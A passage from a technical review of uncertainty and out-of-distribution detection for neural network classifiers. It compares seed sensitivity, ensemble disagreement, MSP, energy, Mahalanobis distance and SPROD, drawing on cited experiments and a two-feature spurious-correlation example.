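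Even the figure for the first detector is uncertain. The main text describes retraining each detector with four seeds, but an appendix describes sampling the same trace again, which would not measure sensitivity to training. Another table attributes all 28.2 points to four sources of randomness, such as dropout and starting weights, which leaves none for the alterations. The seed's share is exactly 30% for four detectors, which would be a surprising coincidence if each were measured separately.

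Averaging over four seeds reduced the rate of changes only from 28.2% to 24.1%. If seeds had independently caused most of the changes, averaging should have removed a large part of them. The study is a good reason to retrain a detector before trusting its output on a single trace, but the reported percentages need confirmation.

### Does disagreement shrink as models grow?

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of five Pythia runs on ordinary text, at each size from 14 million to 410 million weights. It measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities.

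The runs first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply when they began to use context, even though every run was getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

Runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they differed more at the end of training than before it began. If unfamiliar inputs behave like rare words, runs may still disagree on them after training, and a detector could use that disagreement to identify them.

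Disagreement between seeds on a specific skill can grow with model size before it shrinks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that models of the same size can split into two groups, depending on the seed: those that master a task and those that fail. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces the split to whether and when a run learns particular attention patterns, and reports that larger models are more likely to succeed.

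Suppose the successful runs all give the right answer to a yes-or-no question and the others give the wrong one. If 5% of small models, 50% of medium ones and 95% of large ones succeed, two runs of the same size disagree with probability 9.5%, 50% and 9.5%, respectively. Disagreement is equally low for small and large models, although most of the small ones are wrong.

Reward models show no clear decline with size. Eisenstein and colleagues compared how a reward model scored its own choices with how models from other pretraining runs scored them, and the gap persisted from 220 million to 3 billion weights. All these models are small by current standards, so extending either trend to the largest language models is guesswork.

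## Comparison with out-of-distribution scores

Standard OOD scores use the outputs or internal features of one trained classifier and require no retraining. Measuring sensitivity usually takes much more computation, so it is worth doing only if it flags bad predictions that these scores miss.

### Three standard scores

For each of $K$ known classes, a classifier computes a number called a logit, $v_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{v_k}/\sum_j e^{v_j}$. Written so that a higher value is more suspicious, three of the best-known OOD scores are:

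$$s_{\text{MSP}} = 1 - \max_k p_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\ln\sum_k e^{v_k}, \qquad s_{\text{Mahalanobis}} = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

MSP (maximum softmax probability) is the maximum-probability baseline from the CelebA experiment with glasses and hats. In the Mahalanobis distance, $h$ is the vector of activations in the network's last hidden layer, $\mu_c$ is the average of $h$ over the training examples of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance of $h$ over the training examples. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples vary little.

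MSP and energy differ because softmax doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits. With two classes, logits of (4, 0) and (14, 10) both give an MSP score of 0.018. Their energies are −4.02 and −14.02, so only the energy score ranks the first input as more suspicious. This difference helps detection if unfamiliar inputs tend to produce low logits for every class.

The two-feature example shows how these scores differ from sensitivity. The linear model has no hidden layer, so the distance uses the inputs themselves. All the training examples in a class are identical, so $\Sigma$ is zero and the calculation adds a small constant $\alpha$ to its diagonal. The size of the prediction serves as the model's confidence, and both MSP and energy fall as that size grows.

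| Quantity | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence with weights (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Confidence with weights (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | $8/\alpha$ | $4/\alpha$ |
| Spread between training runs | 0 | 0 | $2s$ |

A model that relies on one feature is as confident on the conflict input (1, −1) as on a training example, so neither MSP nor energy flags it. The Mahalanobis distance flags it, but gives a higher score to (3, 3), even though every model that fits the data gives the same answer there. In a deep network, the distance can also miss the conflict input. If the last hidden layer represents only the scanner mark, an unmarked scan of a malignant tumour has the same features as an ordinary benign scan.

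| Method | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- |
| MSP | Is this model unsure which known class to choose? |
| Energy | Are the logits low for every known class? |
| Mahalanobis distance | Are the internal features far from those of every training class? |
| Sensitivity | Would different arbitrary training choices change the answer? |

### Unfamiliar inputs and underdetermined predictions

An input can be unfamiliar without its prediction being underdetermined, and the reverse is also possible:

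| | Determined prediction | Underdetermined prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Familiar input** | (1, 1): a malignant shape with the scanner mark, as in training | A routine breast ultrasound on which retrained networks disagree |
| **Unfamiliar input** | (3, 3): the same two features, but stronger than in any training example | (1, −1): a malignant shape without the mark |

Researchers who evaluate sensitivity by how well it detects OOD inputs count its low score on (3, 3) and its high score on the ultrasound as mistakes, because a perfect OOD detector would flag both unfamiliar inputs. A perfect measure of sensitivity would give the same two scores, since it would flag both underdetermined predictions.

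Inputs from new classes are different, because any answer the model gives is wrong. When networks trained on digits agree that the letter I is a 1, disagreement fails as a warning signal, whatever its purpose.

### Ensemble disagreement on new classes

Many researchers expected ensemble members to disagree more as inputs moved away from the training data. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this on large photographs. They trained five ResNet-50 networks from different seeds on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

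The networks then had to distinguish ordinary test images from those in nine OOD datasets, none of which contained the known classes. The datasets covered closely related ImageNet classes, other objects, varied web photographs, nature photographs, textures, colonoscopy frames, tissue slides, random noise and ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because a trained network labels them confidently. The table gives averages over the nine datasets.

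| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network, MSP | 0.845 | 66.6% |
| One network, entropy | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| One network, energy | 0.886 | 47.7% |
| Five networks, entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Five networks, average of their entropies | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Five networks, mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% |
| Five networks, average of their energies | 0.902 | 43.4% |

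Mutual information, the only score in the table that isolates disagreement, did worst. A single network's entropy did better with a fifth of the computation. Of the four photograph collections, the gap was largest on iNaturalist, which contains nature photographs. FPR@95 there was 90.1% for mutual information and 59.2% for a single network's entropy.

Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy, so it can be large only if the members are individually confident. With two classes, the entropy of the averaged prediction cannot exceed 0.69 nats. If each member's entropy is 0.6, the mutual information is at most 0.09, no matter how much their predictions differ. In this experiment, the networks were individually unsure about many OOD images, which made average entropy a good detector and kept mutual information low.

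The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. Xia and Bouganis suggest that images chosen to produce confident predictions also made the five networks more confident, so their predictions could disagree strongly. This is encouraging for sensitivity because confident errors are the ones MSP misses. However, one deliberately constructed dataset gives little evidence of how often such images occur in practice.

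Ensembles still improve OOD detection, and Xia and Bouganis explain this the same way they explain the gain in accuracy. Each network gives some OOD images too low a score, but different networks make different mistakes, so averaging the scores cancels some of them. Averaging also lowered the FPR@95 of the energy score from 47.7% to 43.4%.

The experiment used one architecture and one ensemble, and later tests show that mutual information does not always do worse. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), an ensemble of five networks trained on intensive-care records detected records of newborns with an AUROC of 0.752 using mutual information and 0.701 using MSP. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also reports that, for networks trained on CIFAR-100, mutual information was the more informative score for separating CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100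 images.

Regularised disagreement gets around the limit on mutual information, because it trains its copies to disagree confidently on new classes.

### Disagreement at equal confidence

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, 2022) studied inputs that belong to known classes but differ from the training data. They trained ten five-network ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The shifted test images were newly collected, drawn from different sources, or made by corrupting the original images.

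They divided an ensemble's uncertainty into disagreement and average single-network uncertainty:

$$U(\bar p) = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}_i\big[p_{i,k}\big] + \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M U(p_i), \qquad U(p) = 1-\sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to class $k$. The measure $U$ is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.5 for an even split between two classes.

Overall, disagreement was higher on the shifted images. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images with the same average single-network uncertainty, any difference in disagreement was only a few percentage points or not statistically significant. So the shifted images produced more disagreement because single-network uncertainty was more often high on them. A developer who already knows the networks' average confidence would learn little more about the shift from their disagreement. Xia and Bouganis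 found much the same for new classes, although disagreement was slightly higher on textures than on familiar images with the same average entropy.

Abe and colleagues also examined what disagreement does measure. If $B$ is the squared error of a prediction's probabilities, then

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M B(p_i) - B(\bar p) = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}_i\big[p_{i,k}\big],$$

so disagreement on an input equals the reduction in error from averaging. In their experiments, the inputs that improved most when four ResNet-18 networks replaced one were largely those that improved when a single wider network replaced it. This fits Dern and colleagues' result for random-feature models, where the spread of an ensemble measures how much a prediction would change with infinite width.

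Neither study tested inputs on which a spurious correlation no longer holds. Suppose half of the runs give such an input a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.01. The average single-network uncertainty is only 0.02, but the disagreement is 0.48. On an ordinary input where every run outputs 0.99, the single-network uncertainty is the same and the disagreement is 0. Comparing disagreement at equal confidence would clearly separate these two inputs. The results suggest that such splits were rare in the datasets tested, but they don't show that disagreement fails when a split occurs.

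### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a broader objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate those two classes, but not necessarily features that separate both from aeroplanes. If an aeroplane happens to share a feature that the network uses to recognise dogs, the network could label it "dog" with high confidence. Li and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained only on known classes lacks the information that OOD detection requires, and that no small change to the score can supply it.

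Their experiments show that scores based on features and scores based on confidence can both fail. A ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs features that largely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Confidence can be low on familiar images and high on unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network may reasonably be unsure which label to choose. Using confidence to separate these photographs from images of new classes gave an AUROC of about 0.6. Networks trained on ImageNet were also about as confident on images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on familiar images.

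Li and colleagues then measured how much of the error comes from the features and how much from the score. Their oracle test has three steps:

1. Extract the last hidden layer's features for familiar images and for images from an OOD dataset.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, using the correct answers that a real detector would not have.
3. Measure the linear classifier's AUROC on held-out images from both groups.

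They call the gap between this AUROC and 1 irreducible error. For new classes that resemble ImageNet's, it was still more than five percentage points with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a large model pretrained on internet-scale data. They also computed the Mahalanobis distance with the best set of feature directions for each OOD dataset, which raised its AUROC by over ten points on average. But with ViT-S/16, a smaller network, the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which OOD inputs will arrive cannot choose the right directions in advance.

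"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because the test only bounds what a linear score can achieve with the last layer's features. A curved boundary might separate the groups better, and the Mahalanobis distance has curved boundaries. Earlier layers' features may also contain information that the last layer has lost.

Li and colleagues extend the objection to ensembles and other measures of uncertainty about a model's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though inputs can still be OOD. The researchers trained a linear layer on a ResNet-18's features to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the uncertainty about its weights with a Laplace approximation. With more training data, OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

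However, more data removes uncertainty only in directions that the data constrain. Take the two-feature example with a standard Bayesian calculation, where each weight has prior variance 1 and the labels have noise variance 1. After $n$ training examples, the variance of the prediction is

$$\frac{18}{1+2n} \text{ on } (3,3) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 \text{ on } (1,-1).$$

With 10,000 examples, the uncertainty is 0.0009 on (3, 3) and still 2 on the conflict input. So Li and colleagues are right that uncertainty about the weights cannot identify every unfamiliar input, because it approaches zero on (3, 3) as the data grows. But it stays high on the conflict input, however much data of the same kind the developer collects.

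### Reducible error as a separate target

The objection is weaker if the aim is to find unreliable predictions. A noisy scan of a known disease is OOD, but a doctor would usually prefer a correct diagnosis to a warning that the image is unusual. Li and colleagues themselves say that generalising to such inputs is often more useful than detecting them. But their objection fully applies to new classes. If every training run learns the same features for telling cats from dogs, all of them may confidently label an aeroplane "dog". Sensitivity would then be low even though the model cannot classify the input correctly.

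Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the distinction precise. The best possible score for OOD detection is the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)},$$

which measures how much more common an input is in the new data than in the training distribution. It does not depend on the labels or the model's predictions. Mutual information estimates something else, called regret: the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. Suppose 70% of experts call a scan malignant. A model that gives it a 70% probability has no regret, even though its label "malignant" disagrees with 30% of the experts. For an exact Bayesian model, mutual information equals the expected regret, if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label.

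Paplhám and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice by ranking fourteen uncertainty methods twice, once by how well they identified regret and once by how well they detected OOD inputs. They used CIFAR-10H, which provides about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, to estimate the best possible prediction. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100 and 0.04 when they came from less similar datasets. Repeating the regret ranking with another seed gave a correlation of 0.93 with the original, so noise does not explain the low correlations between the two rankings.

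The size of the mismatch varied. With two other loss functions, the correlations on CIFAR-10H ranged from 0.22 to 0.53, and on a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age they were 0.64 and 0.47. Still, a method's OOD results are a poor predictor of how well it finds reducible errors. Xia and Bouganis's results therefore provide little evidence about how well mutual information warns of such errors. Paplhám and colleagues measured regret on ordinary test images, so their results don't establish how well mutual information flags conflict inputs.

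### How spurious correlations affect OOD scores

Spurious correlations also make standard OOD scores less reliable. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of input from new classes. A spurious OOD input, such as a photograph of water without a bird, contains a feature that correlated with a known class in training but no object from any known class, while a non-spurious one, such as a photograph of a house number, contains neither.

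The table shows FPR@95 for the energy score on ResNet-18 networks trained on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds appeared on the matching background. Ordinary images are the positives.

| Birds on matching background | Backgrounds without birds | Other scenes (LSUN) | House numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 59.9% | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 43.3% | 25.5% |
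| 90% | 74.4% | 52.7% | 43.9% |

Detection worsened even for house numbers, which are unrelated to the correlation. The figures for empty backgrounds varied by about 12 points between the four runs, so that trend is less certain. The networks labelled 93.9% of the water backgrounds "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land backgrounds "landbird", which shows how strongly the background influenced them.

At the 70% level, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR@95 of 0.8% on non-spurious images, compared with 47.5% for MSP. On empty backgrounds it was only slightly better than MSP, at 69.4% compared with 74.7%. Distance in feature space helps little when much of what the features represent is background.

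Sensitivity could help here if different runs relied on different features. In the two-feature example, a scan with the mark but no information about a tumour's shape is (0, 1). A run that relies on the mark predicts 1 and a run that relies on shape predicts 0, so the spread is $s$, half the spread on the conflict input. If every run relied on the mark, they would all confidently predict "malignant". Ming and colleagues compared only single-network scores, so their results don't show which case is more common.

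### Prototypes that allow for exceptions

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed a distance-based remedy called SPROD. It uses a pretrained network to turn images into features and needs no further training:

1. Rescale each training image's feature vector to length 1, and average the vectors in each class to get a prototype.
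2. Assign each training image to the nearest prototype. Within each class, create one prototype for the correctly assigned images and another for each wrong class to which images were assigned.
3. Reassign each image to the nearest prototype of its own class, and recalculate the averages.

The OOD score is the distance to the nearest prototype. On Waterbirds, the first prototype for waterbirds mostly reflects birds on water, so a waterbird on land may be closer to the landbird prototype. The second step gives such exceptions their own prototype. The waterbird prototype then depends less on the water background, so an image of an empty lake should be further from it.

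Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other scores on five datasets of spurious OOD images. The table shows AUROCs for some of them, computed from ResNet-50 features. UrbanCars has city and country cars whose type correlates with the background and with another object. The animal photographs have backgrounds that correlate with the animal. Spurious ImageNet shows things such as bird feeders or graffiti without the objects that usually accompany them.

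| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals | Spurious ImageNet | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Energy | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| SPROD | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

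MSP and energy were worse than chance on CelebA and UrbanCars, so OOD images there tended to get less anomalous scores than in-distribution images. SPROD had the highest AUROC on every dataset, although its 0.62 on CelebA is poor. Much of its success seems to come from measuring distances in pretrained features, because the simple nearest-neighbour score did almost as well on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning the ResNet on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, probably because the features then reflected the spurious correlation more strongly.

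SPROD detects new classes, and developers should not expect it to flag conflict inputs. It gives exceptions their own prototypes, which makes a new photograph of a waterbird on land look more familiar. This helps if SPROD also classifies the bird correctly, but a developer who keeps the original classifier gets no warning that its answer may depend on the background. The refinement works only if the training data contain exceptions that the first prototypes misclassify.

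### Scoring detectors by the errors they catch

Failure detection means identifying wrong predictions, whatever their cause. This includes mistakes on familiar images, even though a detector should accept those images in an OOD benchmark.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Li and colleagues above) evaluates both kinds of failure together. Its test sets mix familiar images with images from new classes, and an accepted prediction counts as an error if the image is misclassified or OOD. The table shows the error rate among accepted images, averaged as the detector goes from accepting almost no familiar images to accepting all of them, so lower is better. The mixtures differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

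| Score | CIFAR-100, similar new classes | CIFAR-100, dissimilar new classes | ImageNet, similar new classes | ImageNet, dissimilar new classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 20.3% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Energy | 20.6% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 21.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 34.0% | 46.5% | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| MSP and Mahalanobis | 20.2% | 35.5% | 22.6% | 7.7% |

MSP had the lowest error rate of the three single scores in every column except the second. On ImageNet, energy more than doubled the error rate for dissimilar classes. The last row uses separate thresholds for MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, and accepts an image only if it passes both. This combination does better than MSP alone in every column, but the comparison favors it because its thresholds are the pair that works best on the test data, so it can never do worse than either score alone. In a small test with thresholds chosen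 on other images, combining MSP with another OOD score still raised F1, which combines precision and recall, slightly, from 24.9 for the better single score to 26.0.

Confidence is hard to beat for detecting mistakes on familiar images. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on four image datasets. Simple scores based on predicted probabilities were best at detecting misclassified images, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For OOD images, the best kind of score depended on the network and on how different the images were from the training images. In *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a small test on CIFAR-10 with one seed, MSP detected errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for a simple feature distance. Adding the distance to a combination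 of MSP and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881.

In Paplhám and colleagues' analysis, the best score for catching errors is the total expected loss, which includes both reducible error and unavoidable ambiguity. This explains why confidence does well. Mutual information should do less well because it leaves out the ambiguity, so it misses errors on inputs such as a blurred scan. A developer with an ensemble can therefore use the entropy of the averaged prediction to catch errors of all kinds, and mutual information to find the predictions that depend on arbitrary training choices.

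However, *SABRE* (2026) reports that the AUROC of the confidence score MSP fell from 0.88 for detecting nature photographs to 0.30 on a benchmark of tissue images, where energy also fell below chance. The Mahalanobis distance still performed well. A score chosen for its results on everyday photographs may therefore do worse than chance on medical images.

OOD scores also depend on arbitrary choices of their own. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, resampled the reference images from which a distance-based detector calculates its class averages, and measured how much each input's score changed. For most inputs, the standard deviation is approximately

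$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of reference images in the class nearest to the input, and $\sigma$ is the spread of that class's features in the input's direction. In their data on skin lesions, the largest class had 4,693 reference images and the smallest had 80. With the same $\sigma$, scores for the smallest class would vary 7.7 times as much.

Lee and Kang tested 11 common OOD scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and nine tended to be higher where the detector's verdict varied less. A high OOD score therefore does not indicate that the verdict is unstable. Their measure describes the detector and not the classifier, so it does not show whether retraining would change the predicted label, and a detector can also be consistently wrong.

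None of these benchmarks isolates conflict inputs, where sensitivity has the clearest potential advantage over standard scores. A direct test would be to train networks from many seeds, hold out inputs on which a known correlation breaks, and compare how many errors each score detects at the same false-alarm rate.

### What each approach requires

MSP needs only the output probabilities, so it works even when a company provides access to a model but not its weights. The Mahalanobis distance and SPROD need internal features and labelled training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with training inputs, so an ensemble needs no stored summary of the training data.

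The table lists what each approach needs in addition to one trained classifier with $K$ classes.

| Approach | Extra training runs | Extra memory | Unlabelled data | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | None | None | No | Output probabilities |
| Energy | None | None | No | Logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | None | $K$ class averages and a covariance matrix | No | Internal features and labelled training data |
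| SPROD | None | Up to $K$ prototypes per class | No | Internal features and labelled training data |
| Retraining with $M$ seeds | $M-1$ | $M-1$ copies of the weights | No | Training data and code |
| Local ensemble | None | One vector as long as the weights for each steep direction | No | Weights, gradients and training data |
| Sketched Lanczos | None | Short vectors, plus roughly one copy of the weights | No | Weights, gradients and training data |
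| Regularised disagreement (ERD) | A few fine-tuning runs per batch | A few copies of the weights | Yes, with some examples of the new classes | Weights and labelled training data |
| Detectron | Up to five per batch, plus 100 calibration rounds | Up to five copies of the weights | Yes, the batch to be tested | Weights and labelled training data |
| D-BAT | One for each additional model | One copy of the weights per model | Yes, ideally conflict inputs | Training data and code |
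| DivDis | One run that trains all the heads | One small output layer per head | Yes, ideally half conflict inputs | Training data and code, plus a few labels to choose a head |
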